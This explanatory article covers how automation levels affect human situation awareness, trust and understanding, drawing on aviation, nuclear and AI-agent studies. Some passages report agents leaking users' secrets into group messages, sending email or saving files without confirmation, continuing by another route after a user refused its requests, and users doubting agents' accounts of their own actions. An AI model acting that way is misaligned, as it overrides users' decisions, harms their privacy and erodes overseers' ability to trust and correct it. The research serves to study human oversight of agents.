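# Explanations in highly automated AI systems and the uncertainty of their users

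## What is a highly automated AI system, and what does it mean to explain one?

*Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing, on its own, a job that a person used to do. This definition covers thermostats and autopilots, as well as the AI systems that now screen job applications, write and run computer code, and decide who gets credit. The more of a job the software does, the less the people around it tend to see of how it reached the result. An explanation is an account, for a person, of what a system did or will do, and why. It should make up for some of what people no longer see.

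Researchers have not settled whether the most automated systems need the fullest explanations. They first studied this question with pilots and control-room operators, and are now studying it again with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal someone has set.

### Stages, levels and the degree of automation

Much of this research is based on a model from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which was designed to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. The model has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A machine can take over any of these stages, each to a different extent. For example, a hospital might let software make a diagnosis by itself but leave the treatment to a doctor.

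The extent of automation is called its level. The idea of levels is older than that of stages and goes back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for controlling undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). When the task is choosing an action, software at a low level lists options. At higher levels, it picks one and either waits for a person to agree or goes ahead unless the person objects. At the highest level, it acts without asking.

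The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, judged by how many stages it covers and how independently it acts in each (its level). If all else is equal, a system is more automated when it acts at a higher level or reaches a later stage. This only allows systems to be ranked, not to be described as, say, twice as automated as one another, and some pairs can't be ranked. For example, there is no principled way to say whether a program that analyses a medical scan without help and then stops is more automated than one that does only a rough analysis but also suggests a treatment.

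A highly automated system is highly automated in all or nearly all of the four stages. If no person decides anything between data collection and the final action, the system is an automated pipeline.

### One loan application at four degrees

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone with two part-time jobs. The bank could have relied on software to very different degrees in making that decision.

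| What the software does | What the bank employee can see | What the applicant can see |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the file | Every document, and the reasons for the refusal, since the employee made the decision | A letter, and a person who can say why |
| Collects the file and scores it | The documents and the score, but often not how one led to the other | A letter, and a person who can give reasons up to the point where the score comes in |
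| Collects, scores and recommends refusal | A recommendation to confirm, with the documents a click away | A letter from an employee, with no sign of how closely the employee looked |
| Collects, scores, refuses and sends the letter | A line in a log, until somebody complains | A letter with a stock reason |

Suppose the software missed one of the two payslips. If it only collects the file, the employee who reads it will probably notice that the applicant's rent is higher than the listed income, and call to check. If the software also produces a score, the employee sees a low number but still has to make the decision, which is a reason to open the documents. If it recommends a decision, the employee no longer has that reason, can confirm the recommendation in a second, and may have forty more to get through that day. If the software sends the letter itself, the first person who could notice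 the mistake is the applicant, who reads "income too low" and doesn't know which income the software counted.

The letter's stock reason is a faithful explanation of the score, meaning that it reports the actual cause. The score was low because the recorded income was low. But the mistake happened while the software was gathering information, so even a detailed explanation of the scoring will not reveal the mistake unless it also shows the information used.

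None of this has to happen, because software can record every document it read and every rule it applied, which is more than a loan officer can remember. A bank could automate the whole process and still show both people the full record. But as the degree of automation rises, the bank no longer has a person who has already looked at the case. In experiments, operators tend to understand less of what is going on as automation takes over more of the task.

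### Supervisors, delegating users and affected persons

The employee who checks the software's recommendations is a supervisor, someone who watches over a system and can step in. The applicant is an affected person, someone who did not choose the system and has no controls. Data protection law does, however, give affected persons certain rights when a decision is "solely automated", that is, made without meaningful human involvement.

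A delegating user gives a system one of their own tasks to do. If the applicant had told an AI agent to find a lender and fill in the forms, they would be a delegating user of that agent and also a person affected by the bank's software.

A system's design determines how much control users keep when they delegate a task to it. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat, either for a weekly work meeting or to plan a family trip. Three versions of the agent did the same task. The first waited for the participant to approve every message. The second asked for approval only when a separate check flagged something sensitive. The third sent every message while the participant watched, unable to intervene.

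The person who delegates a task to an AI agent often has to supervise it too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users pursue a goal while also having to approve the agent's actions, check its choices and anticipate their possible consequences. They argue that current products almost entirely lack the means to supervise agents well. Control-room operators, by contrast, are employed to supervise and have training and screens designed for it.

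### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude: a person's sense that someone or something will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the software's output or leaving it unchecked. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. The bank employee with forty files, for example, may seriously doubt the score and still confirm it.

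Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) behaved similarly. Interviews and think-aloud sessions showed that they trusted AI less than human experts as a source of knowledge, but relied on it more because they found it socially easier to turn to.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in or reliance on a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. The corresponding behaviours are misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

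*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines calibration by whether people's trust and reliance match what the system can do under the conditions they actually meet. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore not a good result in itself, yet many experiments still record only a general self-report.

Counting how often people accept the output is not enough either. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. If the loan software is right in 95 cases out of 100, an employee who confirms everything will also be right 95 times, having let through all five mistakes. A second employee who catches three of the five mistakes but wrongly overrules three good recommendations will also be right 95 times, but only this employee was exercising any judgement, even if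 some of it was bad.

Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novice participants, so they provide little evidence about trained supervisors. Researchers also often measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) highlights this problem in its discussion.

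In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic takes the gradual rise to suggest a "steady accumulation of trust", but it measured reliance rather than trust. It grants that some users may simply have been changing a default setting that asks for approval of each action. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching the agent and intervening instead.

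### Two meanings of transparency, and five things to be unsure about

Transparency is a common remedy for poor calibration, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes "seeing-through" from "seeing-into". A person sees through a distant robot when steering it involves so little delay, and such good feedback, that they stop noticing the machine. Seeing into a machine requires a display that shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. In most research on supervisors, "automation transparency" means the design of such displays.

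Making software easy to see through can conflict with letting users see into it. An applicant who photographs a payslip and gets an answer ten seconds later barely notices the software. That is excellent design for seeing through, but the applicant can't see how the software reached its answer.

What, why and what next are also three of the five things that a person may be unsure about. The refused applicant could ask all five:

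- What did the system do? The applicant does not know which documents the software read.
- Why did it do that? "Income too low" leaves open how low, and by what rule.
- Is the result right? Here it is not, because of the missing payslip.
- What comes next? The refusal might go on a record that other lenders consult.
- Who answers for it? Candidates include the bank, the firm that built the software and the employee whose name is on the letter.

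An explanation can cover what the system did, why, and what it will do next, but it does not establish that the result is right. To check the result, somebody has to compare the recorded income with the payslips, although a good explanation shows them where to look. The bank also has to make someone responsible for the decision, since displaying an explanation does not determine who that is.

Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent produces plans, tool choices, exchanges between its parts and long stretches of written reasoning faster than anyone can review them. In practice, it can therefore be impossible for anyone to explain why the agent picked a particular tool, even if they are willing to.

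### From the older scales to AI agents

There is still no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI's definition stresses doing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The paper links this lack of agreement to confusion among users, citing a study by Shome and colleagues that found people were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misjudged when they had to take over, and some hesitated to send an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent might go with it.

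The four stages apply reasonably well to agents, which highly automate all four at once. According to *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), the model of Parasuraman and colleagues predicts that this arrangement places the heaviest burden on the supervisor.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role their design leaves to the user. It illustrates five roles with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work, while the agent offers search terms or summaries. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, divides up the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant cannot take over but can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs a signature for something consequential.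 An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues keep the model and its tools the same at every level of autonomy, which they treat as a design decision. An agent that must ask before each step can have little autonomy even if it is very capable. A limited agent can have a lot, such as one that only does calculations in the background, unsupervised.

Such a simple scale does not distinguish between the stages. In the worked example, the approver's agent finds its own sources, skips articles it cannot open and chooses which data to analyse, without asking. The approver might not notice a gap in what the agent gathered, just as the bank did not notice the missing payslip. The scale also describes only users, who Feng and colleagues allow may be other AI systems, so it does not cover what an affected person can see.

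Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and required each to reach at least the collaborator level. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety.

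## Why does handing over more of a decision leave people less sure of what happened?

Better documentation would help, but people also lose track of automated systems they know well. Pilots and control-room operators train for years on their equipment, yet they sometimes fail to notice that it has gone wrong or can't work out why. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a lecture for NASA, Wickens (2021) gives several causes. People look less at what a reliable machine handles, remember less of what they did not do themselves, often can't see the machine's logic, and gradually lose their own skill.

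All of these, except the loss of skill, reduce situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

### How people lose track

Operators have limited attention and direct it where they expect something to happen. In a model Wickens describes, the chance that they look at part of the workspace rises with how much it stands out, how often something happens there and how much it matters, and falls with the effort of looking. When a machine is nearly always right, people expect nothing to happen, so they stop looking.

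It is often sensible to stop checking software that has been reliable. A bank employee who has opened 500 loan files without finding a mistake can probably spend the time better on other work. But if the software then skips a payslip in the next file, the employee won't know what it did. In Wickens's example from aviation, the crew of a China Airlines flight did not monitor the engine thrust, and the aircraft went into a barrel roll.

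Watching an automated system more closely only partly resolves users' uncertainty because of the generation effect: people remember what they produce themselves better than what they observe. A loan officer who turned down an applicant can probably recall the applicant's rent and two jobs, while someone who watched software do it may recall neither, despite having seen the same file. That person will struggle to say what happened and to predict what the system will do next, since prediction takes a good grasp of the system's present state.

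A person can also see all the readings and still not know why the machine acted on them. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, a 2024 article on flight crews, uses aviation cases to show that cockpit displays can give a crew an incomplete picture of the autopilot, even when it is working as designed. Wickens counts the Boeing 737 Max crashes among these cases because the automation followed a logic that the crew did not expect. People who don't know that logic can't explain what the automation did and have to guess what it will do next.

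Losing skill mostly affects a person's ability to tell whether a result is right. Wickens compares pilots who rarely fly by hand to people who have forgotten long division when the calculator fails. Forgetting long division also makes it harder to spot a wrong answer while the calculator still works. Office staff can lose knowledge this way too. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation and concluded that staff who no longer carry out a process can forget how it works. This probably takes months or years, so experiments that last an afternoon can't show it.

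None of this directly explains why people are unsure who is responsible for a decision. But Vu and colleagues report that when something goes wrong, people tend to blame the technology and overlook their own responsibility, more so at higher degrees of automation.

### What 18 experiments found

If these explanations are right, people should cope worse with a failure the more the machine was doing before it. Individual experiments had mixed results, partly because many were small. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by how well people did, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

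The measure was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares every pair of versions. A pair agrees if the more automated version also has the higher score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. If there are no ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from +1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Three versions make three pairs, so if one pair agrees and two disagree, tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

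| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance, when people must take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better results while the machine worked and worse results once it broke down. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Tau measures only the direction and consistency of the pattern, not its size, so an operator who reacts half a second late and one who causes a collision could produce the same number.

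The average makes the evidence on situation awareness look stronger than it is. Situation awareness fell as automation rose in five of the eleven experiments, showed no difference in four and rose in two. Wickens grants in the lecture that the effect was weak, and that a correlation does not show that lost awareness causes the poor recovery. Onnasch and colleagues had to treat every non-significant difference as a tie, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. A tau of zero can therefore mean that automation made no difference, or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

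The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to helping choose the action, or choosing it outright. Six of the experiments covered this step. In these, the correlation with return-to-manual performance was −0.90, though only a few of the six had measured that performance. In the loan example, this is the step from a score to a recommended refusal. The employee no longer has to put the facts together, and so will probably remember fewer of them.

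Letting people keep even the last step of a decision may help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, while the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the work was divided this way than under full automation.

### A robotic arm that followed the wrong line

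In an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014), 36 people operated a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts use to move cargo. The task is hard because the operator must combine three camera views to work out where the arm is. Wickens's lecture compares three ways of doing it. In the first, the operator steered the arm manually towards a set of coordinates. In the second, the operator still steered, but an orange line showed the correct path. In the third, an autopilot followed the line.

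Participants practised for several hours with automation that never failed, then did seven trials. Everything worked in the first six, and people did better with the orange line than without it, and best with the autopilot. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table and the autopilot followed it. The alarm that should have warned of the obstacle also failed. Operators under manual control received wrong coordinates too, so they could make the same mistake.

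The researchers counted how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. Autopilot users did worst. People with the orange line had gained some of the benefit in the routine trials, and their performance suffered little when the line was wrong.

Both automated versions contained the same error before the arm moved, but they differed in who steered. A person who steers has to watch the arm, and so has a chance of seeing the table in time. As with the missing payslip, the person most likely to catch such an error is someone who still has to use the information.

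The same NASA project produced a computer model of the operator that includes where the operator looks. In *MIDAS-FAST*, Sebok, Wickens and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the model's predicted likelihood that people would detect automation failures and how often they did. This fits the idea that people miss failures because they are looking elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out the other causes, since people who look less at a process will also remember less of it.

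Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage of automation seems preferable. Onnasch and colleagues were less confident that such an optimum exists, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. But they agreed that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out the action.

### Twelve seconds in air traffic control

A newer and much larger experiment found a smaller disadvantage. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic and had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending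 one aircraft higher, and added a line to a log.

Each student faced 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions, and the software missed the same six in both groups. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to fix the conflicts it had missed, but they did not overlook significantly more of them.

The delay fits the trade-off, but its cause is less clear. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they can't say whether the slower students had lost track of the traffic. The students with the less automated version also raised more false alarms, intervening between aircraft that would have passed safely, so they may have been faster partly because they were more willing to intervene.

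The software also failed on one conflict in five, so participants had little reason to think it was perfect. Wickens argues that the first failure after a long run of success is the most dangerous, because nobody expects it. An experiment with six failures in 90 minutes could therefore understate the danger of relying on software that fails once a year.

Being busy made the students worse at catching failures, although a common explanation for missed failures is that operators with too little to do stop paying attention. The students rated their workload every three minutes on a ten-point scale, and for each point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to fix a missed conflict. Tiredness had a similar but smaller effect. An employee with forty files to confirm may therefore miss a mistake because there are so many files, as well as because the software has usually been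 right.

### Do trained professionals lose track too?

Students took part in all but four of the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the results apply to professionals doing realistic work.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examines four studies in nuclear plant simulators. In one, the automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with its failures. Experts searched the data for moments when a crew had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases, but closer analysis did not show the expected drop in performance. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness or on handling failures. This second study is weak evidence about professionals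 because, according to the slides, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the software.

Their main published test, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), did use licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. It compared working through procedures manually with using software at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and crews handled faults no worse.

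In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, while the software that helped the crew kept working. Software that helps people manage faults should help them with a stuck valve, so a good result there is little evidence of what happens when the software itself is wrong.

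This seems right but needs careful wording, because real failures often begin outside the automation. In the robotic-arm experiment, the autopilot worked perfectly but followed bad coordinates. The key question is whether the automation passes the error on to the person or acts on it, and in the nuclear experiment it did neither.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised how the experiment measured situation awareness. The experimenters asked operators which readings were important, rather than what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The objection is strong because it applies to the most striking result, the rise in situation awareness.

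Two further objections were that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to reveal a real difference in how they handled failures, and that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off. Finally, the operators' own ratings followed the lumberjack pattern, as they reported more difficulty staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance did not change, but experienced operators may notice that they are falling out of the loop before their performance suffers.

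The wider evidence has the same problem of size. Jamieson and Skraaning list six studies from realistic settings, and none shows situation awareness, or performance when the automation fails, falling as automation increases. Most of the listed correlations are zero, which again may mean only that the difference was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that researchers have shown the trade-off in simplified tasks with novices but have not settled whether it holds for trained crews, which Wickens and colleagues themselves call an open issue.

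Skraaning has since turned to failures closer to those in real plants. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes experiments in which, for example, automatic systems work against each other.

### From control rooms to AI agents

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying them to agents takes some guesswork. Vu and colleagues warn against applying such findings directly even to ordinary office software, because most of the research concerns people controlling complex technical systems, often in emergencies.

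The meta-analysis found the most harm when automation moved from analysing information to making the choice. This finding is the most likely to carry over to agents, because they make choices too. The generation effect doesn't depend on cockpits or robotic arms, so somebody who lets an agent plan a data analysis will probably remember less about the data than somebody who planned it themselves.

The dispute about professionals matters less for most delegating users, who are more like the students than like licensed nuclear crews. They usually have no training in how the agent fails, and many give it work they couldn't do themselves. A person who has never programmed has no skill to lose and can't judge the agent's code even on the first day. An experienced programmer can judge it, but may get worse at this after a year of writing little code by hand. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding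 agent interrupt it more often, but that doesn't show that they catch the mistakes that matter.

The findings on return-to-manual performance apply less well to AI agents. In the experiments, a failure became apparent within seconds or minutes, as when the arm hit the table, and the person then took over the same task. When an agent leaves an important article out of a report, nothing alerts the user, who may not find out for weeks, if ever. By then, the mistake may have affected many later steps.

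The user of an agent, though, often has time that an air traffic controller lacks. Twelve seconds hardly matter for a report due on Friday. A good record of the agent's steps can also partly replace the user's memory of them. For agents, then, a mistake that nobody notices is probably a bigger risk than a slow reaction to one that somebody does.

The results apply least to the people affected by a decision. An applicant who is refused a loan is uncertain because the software's logic is hidden and they have never seen the file. They never monitored the software or did its job themselves, so lapses in attention and loss of skill don't explain their uncertainty.

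It is also hard to measure how automated an agent is in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate the level of automation in six nuclear scenarios from records of what the machines and operators did, and found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. If an agent asks for approval forty times an hour and the user clicks "yes" each time without reading, the agent is in effect choosing every action, even though the number of approvals suggests close supervision. Asking users to pick between two plans might give them more control over the decision and help them remember it, but only if they have to understand the plans to pick one.

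## Do people trust and understand a system less as it does more by itself?

In recent experiments with AI agents, trust depended more on what the agent was about to do, and whether it stopped to ask first, than on how independent it was. Trust did not fall steadily as agents became more independent. The effect on understanding was clearer. People knew less about the work when an agent did most of it, and they did not always notice what they had missed.

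Felt trust, felt understanding and actual understanding are easy to confuse. Felt trust is the trust people report on a questionnaire. Felt understanding is how well they think they follow what the system does, and actual understanding is how well they do when tested. Schrills (2025), in *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, developed a scale for how people experience automated information processing, and notes that suitable measures were lacking when the work began. Nearly all participants in the studies below were delegating users, so the results may not apply to trained supervisors or to people a system makes decisions about.

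Older research gives a reason to expect trust to fall as a system does more by itself. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites earlier findings that people prefer to lead when they work with AI, and that they accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its output. A survey of 64 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) is consistent with these findings. Only 6% preferred to delegate fully, 42% were comfortable sharing control, 33% preferred to do most of the work themselves with occasional help, and only 5% wanted full manual control.

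But people can prefer control without lacking trust. Someone can trust a travel agent completely and still want to choose their own flights.

### Handing back control at risky moments

The most direct test is the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Their 450 participants used an agent that waited for their approval before sending each message, asked only when a separate check flagged something sensitive, or sent everything itself. Beforehand, participants wrote down real facts they would not want colleagues or relatives to know, such as a debt or a medical appointment. For a third of participants, the agent could read everything they had written, including these secrets. For another third it could read everything except the secrets, and for the rest it could read nothing about them.

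Every agent that knew the secrets put at least one of them into a message. Among people with such an agent, full autonomy did not significantly change trust or privacy concern compared with approving every message. Compared with the same baseline, asking only at risky moments significantly lowered privacy concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49, both on seven-point scales. It did not significantly change how willing people were to use the agent again.

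These results hold only for agents that knew the secrets. Adding the coefficients in the statistical model also gives estimates for the other agents. Each figure in the table is the difference from an agent that waited for approval of every message.

| What the agent could read | Asks at risky moments: privacy concern | Asks at risky moments: trust | Never asks: privacy concern | Never asks: trust |
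|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including secrets | −0.79 | +0.49 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Everything except secrets | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| Nothing | +1.03 | −0.10 | +0.63 | −0.32 |

Zhang and colleagues did not test the lower two rows separately, so small differences there may be noise. But the gain in trust disappears in both, and when the agent had no information about its user, privacy concern was about one point higher if the agent asked at risky moments.

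This is less surprising given that an agent with no sensitive information would hand back control only after a false alarm, and the check raised only three in 2,250 messages. The agent therefore probably sent everything by itself, much like the fully autonomous version. Its users had heard that it would stop for sensitive information but never saw it do so.

People seem to have gained trust from watching the agent stop at the right moment. The check missed 61 of the 377 messages that revealed a secret, and people who had experienced a miss reported 0.58 points less trust than those for whom it had caught every leak.

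### Why did approving everything not help more?

People who approved every message had the most control, but when the agent knew their secrets, they felt less in control than people whose agent asked only at risky moments. Zhang and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in trust was due to differences in perceived control.

Asking only at risky moments raised perceived control by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, and each extra point of perceived control went with 0.42 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives an estimated 0.20-point gain in trust through perceived control, a little under half of the total gain of 0.49. The same calculation for privacy concern gives a reduction of 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the effect came through people thinking the agent had revealed something sensitive, or through how useful they found the agent.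 Neither explained a significant part of it.

Participants answered all these questions in one survey after the chat, so the analysis can't establish which feeling came first. Someone who already trusted the agent may have felt more in control because of that.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that constantly having to approve actions tires people and shifts responsibility onto them. Fatigue seems unlikely here, because each agent wrote only five messages. All three versions also displayed the same warning when the check found something, so the warning alone can't explain the difference. A simpler possibility is that users see some evidence that the safeguard works when an agent normally goes ahead but stops for a secret, whereas they see no such evidence when it stops for everything.

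Approving every message did make most people feel in control (86%) when their agent didn't know their secrets and so couldn't leak them. The lowest figure, 42%, was among people who could only watch while an agent that knew their secrets sent every message.

The experiment lasted only 12 to 15 minutes, the colleagues and relatives were partly scripted software, and the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Zhang et al. also replaced 11 participants because the check caught none of their secrets. Replacing them was reasonable for testing the idea, but it means the design worked better in the experiment than it would in a product with the same check.

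### Does helping to plan the work build trust?

An agent can also involve its user by showing a plan before it starts. He and colleagues tested this with 248 people on six simulated everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

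Neither editing the agent's plan nor approving its steps significantly changed people's trust in the agent on a standard questionnaire. People who could do neither were the most confident in both the plan and its execution. Editing the plan lowered confidence in the plan, and approving steps lowered confidence in the execution. If people simply preferred control, we would expect both to raise confidence.

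Involvement did not improve calibration, so people's lower confidence may not have come from finding real mistakes. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan, and counted the answer as calibrated if they trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibrated answers averaged about 50% in all four groups. Three of the original plans were flawless and three were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%.

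People who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones about as often as the flawless ones. Between 79% and 97% of them trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each flawless one. The plans were convincing, He and colleagues think, because they were well organised and covered most of the request.

In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed one of the transactions. Everyone who couldn't edit the plan failed the task. Of those who could, only 10 to 13% got the right result.

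Editing also made some good plans worse. The agent succeeded at setting an alarm 95% of the time when it did everything itself, but 75% of the time when people edited the plan before the agent carried it out alone. So some of the people who edited plans had good reason to be less confident.

The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, and participants risked no real money. Current agents should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people who rarely see a flawed plan may check less carefully for flaws, as operators of reliable machines tend to do.

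### Some actions need permission

Both experiments varied how independently the agent acted. Pochampally and colleagues kept this the same and varied the task. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files and send messages. On five-point scales, they rated how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

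| Task | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The assignment had the highest stakes because a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong file for a grade. Yet students trusted the agent about as much with it as with the schedule. For the assignment, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check its answer before acting, whereas the email went straight to another person and nobody could take it back.

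Pochampally and colleagues call the resulting dissatisfaction "delegation regret". People regret that the agent did something they would not have authorised, even if it did it well. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Eight were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, although the schedule was useful.

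The study can't show that irreversibility caused the drop in trust because, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge, the email task differed from the others in several ways. Students also rated it the least successful task, at 3.70 out of 5, while the others scored at least 4.30. Trust may have dropped partly because the email was worse.

Professionals set similar limits, however. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other kinds of permission, 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. They were also more willing to grant access when it was clearly limited, or when the agent worked in an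 isolated environment where it could do little damage.

The same person may therefore want an agent to search a thousand files without interruption but to ask before sending one message. A single trust score for the agent doesn't show this difference.

### Feeling sure, and having doubts

In the survey, 73.0% of practitioners said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 24.3% said they partially understood it and 0.9% said they did not understand it. The interviewees were less confident, with almost half describing partial or no understanding.

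Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly. The survey offered fixed answers, while the interviewees spoke freely, and the two groups had different backgrounds. Still, explaining an agent's behaviour aloud may make people notice gaps they overlook when ticking a box. Nobody tested either group, so neither figure measures actual understanding.

The survey answers also conflict somewhat. Of the 115 respondents, 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing, and 73.0% reported full understanding, so at least 41 must have said both.

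People may have meant different things by "understanding". A programmer can know in general how a coding agent works without knowing which files it has just read. One respondent understood the technical setup but still sometimes doubted the agent's account of its own actions. In the interviews, too, people were most sure about what they could see, such as the finished code, and less sure how the agent decided what to do or how it used their data.

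A few interviewees did lose track of what the agent was doing as it became more independent. One found individual permission requests easy to understand, but no longer knew what the agent was doing after switching them off. Another couldn't tell what instructions the agent's sub-agents (helpers it starts for parts of a task) were following. A third refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Such cases are useful for finding problems, but Salerno and colleagues did not vary autonomy, so their interviews can't establish how common the effect is.

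Users' trust in a system also does not always match how well they feel they understand it. One practitioner trusted the tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to". The students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with most other tasks, but their ratings of how well they understood what it would do next did not differ significantly between tasks. With only 20 students, a real difference in these ratings could easily have gone unnoticed.

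### Testing what people understood

Researchers can compare how well people think they understand their own code with how well they actually do by testing them on it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited the code for them, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students that they would be tested afterwards.

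| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

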